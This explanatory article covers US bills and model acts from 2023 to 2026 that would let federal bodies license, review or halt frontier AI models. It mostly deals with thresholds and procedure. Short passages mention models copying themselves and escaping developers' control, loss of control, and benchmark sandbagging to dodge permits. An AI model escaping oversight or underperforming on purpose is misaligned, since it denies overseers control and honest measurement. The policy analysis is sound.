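# US bills and model acts that would let the federal government halt frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

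## What a halt power is and how Congress could create one

A halt power over artificial intelligence is legal authority to stop, pause, restrict, refuse or withdraw the development, release or use of an AI model. Since 2023, members of the US Congress and one advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, have drafted laws that would give a federal body this power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The drafts differ in which models and firms they cover, what fact or finding (the trigger) must exist before anyone may act, which official may act, how long the halt lasts and how a company can challenge it. None was reported to have become law by December 2026. Older export-control and emergency statutes give the executive branch some leverage over AI firms, but Congress did not write them with AI models in mind.

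### What there is to halt

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, computers run text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. Later rounds of training produce a model that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. A large training run takes weeks or months and leaves the developer with files that anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run.

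A developer's staff normally use a model before any customer does. They test it, write software with it and may use it to help build the next model. This is called internal use, while deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. If a halt law covers only deployment, a company can still train any model and run it internally, where a model with access to tools and the internet can already do damage. Covering only training would leave out models that already exist.

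How far a halt can reach after deployment depends on where the model's weights are. Most of the leading American models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests over the internet. An order to stop serving a hosted model can take effect within hours because customers have no copies of the weights. Some developers publish their weights, which people in any country can then download, copy, modify and run on their own machines. A government can order the developer to take down its download page, and can perhaps press other American sites to remove their copies, but it has no practical way to recall the copies people have already downloaded. A halt on these models therefore works fully only if it comes before publication. Stolen weights are equally impractical to recall.

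### Drawing the line around covered models

Each draft needs a rule to separate frontier models from ordinary software. The most common rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. The most common threshold is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government.

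The number is easier to grasp through the rule of thumb that engineers use for an ordinary model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a real run. One such chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach the threshold; 25,000 of them would need about four months.

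Drafters like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it begins, and an inspector can check the figure against chip and electricity records, without anyone first having to agree on what the model will be able to do. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and a small model trained on a large model's outputs can gain much of the large model's ability. A threshold fixed in statute becomes outdated unless an agency has authority to change it.

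Training cost is a similar measure in dollars. Accountants can audit it, but a given sum buys more computation each year, so a model of a given ability tends to fall below a fixed threshold over time. Revenue describes the firm rather than the model. A revenue threshold spares start-ups and universities the paperwork, but it also misses a small company that builds something dangerous. Drafters can combine these measures, for instance by covering only large models built by large companies.

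### Four legal forms

The proposals use four basic forms, sometimes more than one in the same text. One is a licence, or permit, which a company must get before it trains or releases a covered model. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 would have required developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Another is a mandatory test, which makes release conditional on an evaluation. The same two senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would bar a company from deploying an advanced system unless it took part in a federal testing programme.

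An emergency order is a binding instruction to a named developer that takes effect before the usual procedure is complete. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a September 2026 guide to the pending bills from the public radio station WLRN. A standing ban is a prohibition written into the statute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 that they would introduce a permanent ban on developing and deploying "superintelligence".

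These forms differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under a licensing law, the company must show that its plans are acceptable, and the model can't go ahead if the agency is idle or overloaded. Under an emergency-order law, the model keeps running unless the government finds a danger in time. If a law requires testing but lets the company release the model whatever the result, the test provides information but doesn't halt anything by itself. If a bad result blocks release, the test is close to a licence. A ban needs no finding that a particular model is dangerous, but the whole dispute is then about how to define what is banned. Sanders and Casar's summary, as quoted by WLRN, defines artificial superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and someone would have to decide when a system meets that definition.

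Legal authority to halt a model is also useless without the technical means to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain methods for suspending them or shutting them down, including by cutting off users' access. A drafter has to specify separately who may order a company to use those methods and what finding must support the order.

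### Halt powers that already exist

Federal agencies have had the power to halt other dangerous products for decades. Three examples show how widely Congress can vary the conditions for using that power.

Nuclear power is the model for licensing. Under the Atomic Energy Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may revoke a licence for a material false statement in the application, for breaking the licence terms or the commission's rules, or because of conditions that would have justified refusing the licence. The last ground is broad because it lets the commission reconsider its original judgement when it learns new facts. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, generally requires a federal agency to give written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before revoking a licence, except where the violation was wilful or where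 "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

The commission's own regulation uses that exception. *Orders*, a section of the government's online regulations (the eCFR), lets the commission make a suspension effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. The licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. It may also ask the presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect, arguing that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence. The commission's staff must reply within five days and persuade the officer that the evidence is adequate. The suspension stays in force in the meantime because the officer cannot pause it, and even a ruling in the licensee's favour has no effect until the commission itself acts on it.

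In cases of "extreme importance" to national defence or public health and safety, the U.S. Code lets the commission take back nuclear material, or enter a plant and run it, before following the ordinary procedures. The government must pay just compensation for using the plant.

Aviation law sets the lowest bar of the three. *Regulations and orders*, a section of the U.S. Code's transport title, lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration issue an immediate order when he or she "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and that it requires immediate action. The administrator need not give notice or follow the usual rules of agency procedure, but must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency and give it priority when practicable. Because the order rests on an official's opinion, a court reviewing it has less to test than it would under a statute that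 required proof of a specific danger. Federal emergency orders in aviation can also be partial. The Department of Transportation's *Emergency Order establishing operating limitations on the use of navigable airspace* made certain airlines reduce their daily domestic schedules without restricting the rest of their flights. An AI order might similarly limit a model's access to the internet without switching it off.

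Federal law provides a two-step process for halting medical devices. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, if the secretary of health and human services, acting through the Food and Drug Administration, finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious health consequences or death, the secretary must issue an order to stop distribution and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using the device. The company gets an informal hearing within ten days, after which the secretary cancels the order for lack of grounds, leaves it in place, or extends it to a recall. The recall may not take devices back from individuals and can only make sure that they receive notice of the risk, a limit that resembles the difficulty of recalling published model weights.

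Each of these powers is also paired with a system that gives the agency information. Reactor operators hold licences and submit to inspection. Device makers must report information that reasonably suggests their product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. An AI bill that copied only the emergency order would let an official act on a danger without providing a regular way to learn about it, which is one reason several of the proposals combine halt powers with audits, tests or reporting duties.

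### From a document to a law

The AI proposals are at very different stages, though press coverage often calls all of them bills. A framework states principles. It may call for a licence, but it has no operative text, so it usually leaves open the exact trigger, the deadline and the route of appeal. A discussion draft is written as a statute, and its sponsors circulate it for comment before committing to it. A model act is also a complete text, but an outside group writes it for legislators to adopt or borrow from. None of these has formal standing in Congress. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains, only a member of the House or Senate can introduce legislation. A text becomes a bill when it is introduced, and it then receives a number, with the prefix "H.R." in the House or "S." in the Senate. When WLRN published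 its guide in September 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were introduced bills, while the Sanders–Casar ban was still a plan with a published summary.

After a bill is introduced, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, or in the House sometimes to several. The committee's chair then holds most of the power, because the chair chooses which bills get any attention. The committee may hold a hearing with outside witnesses. The most important step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill, meaning send it to the full chamber with a recommendation. A reported bill is still not guaranteed a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor. Most bills that reach it are considered under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but needs a two-thirds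 majority. Most others come up under special terms that a simple majority can approve.

The Senate is slower because a simple majority generally cannot end debate. It can take up or pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, which means a senator asks to proceed and nobody objects. One objection blocks the request, and a senator can place a "hold" on a bill by telling the leadership in advance that he or she will object. The alternative is cloture, a vote to limit debate that usually needs 60 of the 100 senators and takes several days of floor time. A contested bill that would let an official shut down a major company's product would realistically need 60 votes.

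Both chambers must then agree to identical text, either by exchanging amendments or through a joint negotiating committee. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and the Congressional Research Service says overrides are rare. Senate amendments usually need not concern the same subject as the bill they amend, so Congress could also add a halt power to a larger bill, such as the annual defence bill, even if the halt power's own bill never left committee.

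All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Unfinished bills carry over through recesses and the break between a Congress's two annual sessions, but they lapse when the last session finally adjourns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). That session must end by noon on 3 January of the next odd-numbered year. The licensing bills of 2023 and 2024 belonged to the 118th Congress and lapsed in January 2025. Those of 2025 and 2026 belong to the 119th, whose term ends on 3 January 2027. After the midterm elections of November 2026, only a "lame duck" session remained, in which outgoing members can still vote. A bill that both chambers pass in those last weeks can still become law if the president signs it within the ten days, even after the term has ended. A sponsor has to reintroduce any other bill in the new Congress,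 where it gets a new number and starts again in committee.

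## Senate licensing proposals, 2023 to 2024

The licensing proposals that lapsed in January 2025 go back to a hearing on 16 May 2023. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as its senior Republican, questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Over the next nineteen months, senators published two frameworks and one bill. The bill dropped the requirement for a licence to release a model and instead would have given the government 90 days to forbid the release.

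### Altman's licensing agency

Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability in his opening statement, which Hendrix (2023) published the same day in *Transcript*. He was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could "take that license away". The agency would set tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether the model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so the verdict would not rest on the company or the agency alone.

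Senator Lindsey Graham had already asked Altman about withdrawing licences. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and argued that a company would behave better if an agency could put it out of business. Altman agreed that the agency should clearly have this power. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and a monitoring agency with authority to "call things back" afterwards. Montgomery resisted, as IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, but under questioning she acknowledged that some AI tools might need a licence.

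Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. He did not want licences for the models of 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would identify the systems it covered, Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest method, though perhaps not the best. He expected the threshold to need changing as training became more efficient. He preferred to list dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

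Hawley raised a different kind of halt, a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Thousands of people, including Marcus, had recently signed an open letter calling for one. Altman objected to a "calendar-clock pause" because nobody knew what would happen after the six months. He thought developers might one day need to stop because they had found something they did not understand, but he saw no such reason yet and wanted any decision to pause to be based on safety standards. Marcus said he supported the letter in spirit, but he wanted to pause deployment to very large numbers of people instead, until developers could make a convincing case that a model was safe.

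### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on 8 September 2023. The short outline begins with licensing, then covers legal liability, export controls, transparency and consumer protection. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The GPT-4 example is the only indication of how capable a general-purpose model must be for registration to apply, because the senators gave no compute threshold or list of capabilities.

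To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might also enforce the rules. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would apply to the body's staff to keep the industry from controlling its regulator.

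Nearly all of these conditions concern how a company is run. The framework has no rule for a well-run company whose model fails a test, and no provision for suspending or revoking a licence, although senators and witnesses had discussed withdrawal at length in May. The word "license" may imply a power to revoke, but a statute would still have to settle who could revoke, on what finding, whether the company could keep operating during a dispute, and whether losing the licence would force it to shut down models already in use. The "safety brakes" the framework calls for are people's rights to be told when a company uses AI to make important decisions about them and to have a human review those decisions, not a power to halt a model.

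The framework also does not specify whether a company would need a licence before training a model or only before releasing it. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a plan to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies, which would include training. The framework's wording supports that reading because the licensing requirement applies to companies "developing" such models, but the only condition tied to a particular stage is testing before deployment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that proper licensing of AI developers would first require clear definitions.

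Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, requires testing instead of a licence.

### The Romney group's framework

On 16 April 2024, another group of senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, wrote to the four senators leading the chamber's work on AI about a narrower problem. They proposed permanent federal oversight of four "extreme risks", that AI will help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons (U.S. Senate, 2024). They left disinformation, fraud, bias and job losses to other legislation.

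They relied on warnings from defence, intelligence and energy officials and on some early research into what language models could tell a would-be attacker. They conceded that a determined person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of this information online, but they worried that a model gathers it into one tool that someone without training can question in plain language. They also cited September 2023 testimony that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to such a model.

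The framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. The models would also have to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, described these models as "still yet to be developed", so by the sponsors' account no product then on the market would have needed a licence.

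Under the framework, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases or heavy use to the overseer and know who their customers were, particularly foreign ones. Before starting a training run, a developer would have to notify the overseer that it was working on a frontier model. It would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from leaks and theft. However, the developer would not need permission to train, and the overseer would have no power to stop a training run.

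Before releasing a model, a developer would have to pass an evaluation and get a licence. The evaluation could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might get one for open-source release, while a riskier model might get one for vetted customers or limited public use. The tiers account for the difficulty of recalling published weights and would give the regulator an option between full approval and refusal. The senators did not define the boundaries between tiers or explain whether the regulator could move a model to a stricter tier after its release.

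Nor did they choose the overseer. They listed four candidates:

- a new body drawing on several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks;
- the Department of Commerce, which already had a standards institute and an export-control bureau;
- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience of nuclear secrets and very large computers;
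- an entirely new agency.

Whichever Congress picked, the senators wanted it to employ both AI engineers and specialists in the four kinds of weapon.

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King invited comments on their framework until 17 May 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, submitted its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that day. MIRI praised the framework but asked the senators to add loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's or operator's instructions in a way they cannot readily stop. It argued that such a system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. A bipartisan Senate report on AI had largely avoided the subject of extreme risks, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error,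 some say* (2024). Romney told Roll Call in June that the United States had still taken no regulatory action to restrict dangerous uses.

### From licence to veto in S. 5616

The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 19 December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, keeps the framework's compute threshold and focus on weapons, and adds radiological weapons to the list of risks. It drops the licence, the tiers and the duty to notify the government before training.

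A model is covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, it is either general-purpose or specialised for biology, chemistry, cyber capabilities or nuclear and radiological work, and it is "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, the last condition would exclude a model still in training because it has no users yet, but other clauses plainly place duties on developers at that stage. Regulations or a court would have had to resolve the conflict.

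The secretary of commerce could not change the definition. At least every two years, the secretary would send Congress any recommended changes, based on what models could do, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt them. The act defines a developer broadly to include anyone who fine-tunes (further trains) a covered model, so a small firm adapting someone else's very large model could fall under the act.

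An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would run the system. Its head, a new under secretary with national security experience, would need Senate confirmation. Eight agencies and departments, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorises $50 million for the office, but Congress would have to provide the money separately.

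Within a year of enactment, the office would design a test for the developer to run itself before sending in the results. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, called this a "take-home test". It would measure how much a model's outputs increase the listed risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without access to any covered model. Search engines and smaller AI models would therefore count towards the baseline. As smaller models improved, the baseline would rise and the added risk from a given covered model would shrink. The office could not require the developer to use the test for any other kind of risk, so it would have no mandate to test for loss of control as such.

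After receiving the results and a written notice, the under secretary "may" review the model. The review must end within 90 days of the under secretary accepting the notice. The under secretary may prohibit deployment after finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, and must notify the company within five days of completing the review. The bill gives the office considerable discretion over prohibitions because it sets no threshold for the probability or scale of harm. It requires no advance guidance on how much mitigation is enough beyond the standard scoring rubrics that the office must write and send to Congress.

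If the office does not respond by the deadline, the company may deploy the model. The bill has no clause that declares a model approved when the deadline passes, but it forbids deploying only those models that the under secretary has prohibited. The sponsors call this a "presumption of approval" in their summary. The bill does not expressly require a company to wait for the review to finish, so a developer might send its notice and release the model the next day unless Commerce used its power to write rules on timing. The bill also sets no consequence for a late review, and American courts often let an agency act after a missed deadline when the statute specifies no penalty, so a prohibition on day 120 might still have been valid.

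The office would have little power over a model already on the market. It could review a model only after the developer gave notice before deployment or requested another review after a prohibition. If new evidence of danger appeared after release, the under secretary could not reopen the case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can do so when it learns facts that would have justified refusing a licence. The attorney general could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief" to enforce the act, which might include an order to stop serving a model whose developer had skipped the test or broken another rule, but the court would have no violation to act on if the developer had followed every rule.

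Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For any other breach of the act or its regulations, the under secretary would impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that never notified the office would risk fines and a court order but not the bill's prison term, because the office could prohibit a model only after reviewing it.

A company that received a prohibition would also receive an explanation. It could submit more material and ask for another review, which the office would have to prioritize. It could also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The prohibition would have no end date, so it would last until a review or appeal succeeded. The bill does not mention judicial review, although general administrative law would probably have let a company challenge a final decision in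 court.

### One model's path under the bill

Training the trillion-weight model from the earlier example on 17 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25, so an American company could have released that model without any test or notice even if Congress had enacted S. 5616 and the office had issued all its rules.

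The company first buys advanced chips or rents them from a cloud provider. The bill requires sellers and cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, including who ultimately owns them and where they will use the product, and to report transactions that might threaten national security. This company is American, so the seller or cloud provider doesn't have to verify it.

If the company owns its data centre, it may have to report the site's location and owner. The duty applies to sites with very fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to reach the model threshold in less than 12 days. The cluster of 25,000 H100 chips from the earlier example falls short of that speed, with a theoretical maximum of about 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Its owner would not have to report it, although the cluster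 could train this model in about four months.

The company can start training without telling anyone. During development, it must follow federal standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful outputs) and report on how it follows them. Once the model is finished, employees can use it for any internal purpose without a review. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

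Before release, the company runs the government's test and finds that the model gives a beginner more help with making a pathogen than other sources would. It trains the model to refuse such requests, repeats the test, and sends the office its results with the required notice. The under secretary accepts the notice and opens a review. On day 90, the office concludes that users can still get around the refusals, and by day 95 the company learns that it may not release the model. The company strengthens the safeguards and asks for another review, which takes up to 95 days, including the notice of the result. If that fails too, an appeal to the secretary adds up to 90 more days. A company that filed each request immediately and was refused every time would wait about 280 days for the department's final decision.

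If the office accepted the safeguards and the company published the weights, other people could retrain the model to remove the refusals. The bill would give the office no power to withdraw its decision.

### The case against licensing and the sponsors' answers

Most of the main objections came up at the hearing in May 2023, several of them from witnesses who wanted an agency. Altman warned that regulation might slow American companies so much that China or another rival moved ahead. The Romney group responded with a fixed 90-day review period and a default in favour of release. Under the bill, the review would start only when the developer submitted its test results, so it would mostly add to the time spent on the company's own testing. The review would be short compared with that testing in the case of GPT-4, which Altman said OpenAI tested for more than six months after training it. The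 bill also has no rule on when an updated model counts as a new one, which would matter to a company that releases improvements every few weeks.

Another worry was that licensing would protect the companies it was supposed to control. Altman said a firm like his could carry a regulatory burden that a smaller one could not, and Marcus warned of rules that accomplish little except to "keep out the little players". The sponsors answered that their requirements would reach only the largest models, and they included language in the bill saying that new rules should not bar new entrants. This was a good answer in 2024, since a company able to pay for 10^26 operations could also afford a federal test. It would have weakened as computation got cheaper, because the bill's threshold would stay fixed until Congress changed it. The fine-tuning clause could also have subjected small firms to the requirements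 from the start.

Hawley raised a more basic objection, telling the witnesses that federal agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. He suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. His framework with Blumenthal combined a licensing body under strict conflict-of-interest rules with a right to sue. S. 5616 includes neither those conflict-of-interest rules nor a right to sue. Lawsuits need no new agency and no prediction about what a model will do, but they come after the harm, and a company could not pay for the damage from a successful biological attack, the sort of event the Romney group had in mind.

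Blumenthal doubted that any agency would work without enough scientific expertise, and said companies would "run circles around" one that lacked it. S. 5616 would have made recruiting easier by letting the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual federal hiring and pay rules. Under a system that presumes approval, though, a staff shortage leads to more releases, rather than the queue it would cause under a true licensing system.

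Critics of compute thresholds argue that computation is a poor guide to danger. S. 5616 partly addresses this objection because it uses computation only to determine which models enter the process, and the decision to prohibit one depends on the risk it poses. A huge but harmless model would be delayed by at most a few months. The bill does not cover dangerous models below the threshold, although Altman said at the hearing that a smaller model can still cause great harm. A specialised biology model trained with 10^25 operations would fall outside the act, even though the definition mentions biology, because a model must also meet the compute condition.

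IBM proposed regulating uses of AI instead. Montgomery argued that the strictest rules should apply to the uses that pose the greatest risk to people, and that existing regulators could start at once. Hirono pointed out that this is difficult with general-purpose models, because people can use the same model to write a joke or commit election fraud. A law on uses can punish the fraud, but it gives nobody a reason to examine the model before people can use it. That is a serious weakness for weapons of mass destruction, where even one misuse may be unacceptable. For most other harms, IBM's approach seems at least as good as a licence, and the Romney group largely conceded this by leaving those harms out of its bill.

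### The end of the bill

Romney introduced S. 5616 with 15 days left in the 118th Congress, shortly before he retired from the Senate. He called the bill a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in the group's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* also endorsed the bill, although the center's own model acts would go further and require permits.

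The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee and took no further action. The American Institute of Physics' science legislation tracker lists the introduction as the only action (*Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*). The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*).

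Some of the industry's support for licensing had also gone. In 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, which had received S. 5616. He and executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, attacked the idea of adopting European-style rules.

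## The Center for AI Policy's model acts, 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group that four volunteers started in June 2023, wanted Congress to pass binding safety rules for the most advanced models. A week before the Romney group released its two-page framework, the center published a complete licensing statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, and announced it in a press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (9 April 2024). The act would require developers of the most worrying models to get a federal permit at four points, from assembling the chips to releasing the model, and would let the government halt the whole frontier industry in an emergency. A year later the center published a second act, which leaves most of the inspection to private auditors.

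The center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later argued that Congress had been ready to act in the spring of 2023, when Altman and others were warning about AI, but that the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer. He wanted a finished text ready for the next time Congress was willing to act.

Few people outside the group seem to have read the text closely, but Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who publishes under his first name, did. The day after the act's release, he went through it section by section in *RTFB* (Zvi 2024) and quoted several of its most disputed clauses.

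### The Gladstone plan

The center had put the act on its website a month before the press release. The page, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), is dated 11 March 2024 and describes the text as corresponding to "Line of Effort 4" in an action plan by Gladstone AI, a small company that the State Department had commissioned to study the national security risks of advanced AI. The 284-page plan groups its recommendations into "lines of effort". The fourth, the one addressed to Congress, calls for a regulatory agency for frontier AI and a legal liability framework for harm caused by AI.

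The center's act turns that recommendation into statutory text. The center praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI companies, but said it disagreed with some of the plan's suggestions. The plan was not government policy, although the State Department commissioned it.

### Four tiers of concern

The act would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Zvi worried that these rules might be too harsh, since they would exclude many people who know the most about frontier models. To help recruitment, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary in many posts.

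The act sorts AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low concern | Those with no capability likely to pose a major security risk. At first, any system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| 2, medium concern | Those with a small chance of acquiring such a capability. At first, any system at or above 10^24 operations that does not belong in a higher tier | Register a training plan, test every month, and stop training and report if the system reaches 80% on any listed benchmark |
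| 3, high concern | Those with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| 4, extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The second tier starts at 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the Senate proposals. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would just reach it, and the cluster of 25,000 H100 chips would reach it in about 28 hours. Zvi, who supports regulation of frontier models, thought the threshold was too low. However, the duties in this tier are light compared with needing a permit, and the act exempts systems that already existed.

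The 80% rule is unusual among halt powers because no official has to decide anything. Once a system scores 80% on a listed benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), the developer must stop training and the system moves into the third tier, where it needs permits. This avoids the delay of an investigation, but developers run the tests themselves, so a company could stay in the second tier by making its model do badly on purpose. The act would treat that as a misdemeanour. Zvi thought it should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application. He also noticed that developers must include the system's final benchmark scores in the plan they file before training, when nobody could know them.

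The agency would review the thresholds for the third tier by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Zvi objected that an official would have to tighten a threshold that had become too loose but would not have to relax one that had become needlessly strict.

The act leaves the agency to define the fourth tier and lists factors it should consider. These include whether the system's design is fundamentally safe, whether there are mathematical proofs that it is robustly aligned (that it reliably does what its developers intend), and whether it is inherently unable to copy itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi thought that almost no system powerful enough for this tier could pass with the methods of 2024, so he read the provision as a ban until better methods exist. He accepted the idea of such a ban but criticised the group for not setting the threshold itself,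 because the agency could set it far too high or far too low.

### A permit for each stage

A third-tier developer would need four kinds of permit. The hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and the owner must apply again before substantially changing or enlarging it. The training permit covers one system with the features the developer declared in advance. A third permit allows someone to possess a given set of weights, and a fourth allows the developer to deploy the final version to a specified group of users. If the model or its user base changes substantially, the developer must apply again to deploy it.

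Three people called "AI judges" would decide each application within 60 days. The agency would pick the panel at random and assign private technical evaluators to help it. The panel could approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on computing power or compulsory insurance. A company that filed its four applications one after another could wait up to 240 days for decisions made on time, though it could probably file some of them together. Under the model act, a late decision would stop the model for as long as the delay lasted, whereas the Senate bill has a 90-day review and defaults to release. The drafters foresaw that the agency might lack the staff to meet the deadline.

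The judges would score each application against published criteria. For training, a developer would describe the maximum capabilities it intended to reach, explain why they were safe, and offer a theory predicting how they would develop. It would also need a plan for what to do if the model departed from those predictions, possibly including a complete halt and a report to the government. An unexpected jump in ability could therefore stop a training run even if nobody had shown that the new ability was dangerous. Unlike the Romney group's bill, the act addresses loss of control. Its training criteria include protection against the model escaping, and its deployment criteria include the danger that the model could survive, copy itself or spread on its own.

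The same scoring system worried Zvi more than anything else in the permit scheme. The act sets no pass mark and leaves most of the standards to the agency. Judges must also consider the applicant's reputation and its willingness to carry out its plans, so a company that met every written requirement could still be denied a permit. He suggested that an administration could use this discretion to deny a permit to Elon Musk, or to keep newcomers out. But he did not claim to have a better design. He thought fixed rules would encourage companies to comply on paper while ignoring the purpose of the law, and that rules strict enough to prevent this would have to be much harsher for everyone.

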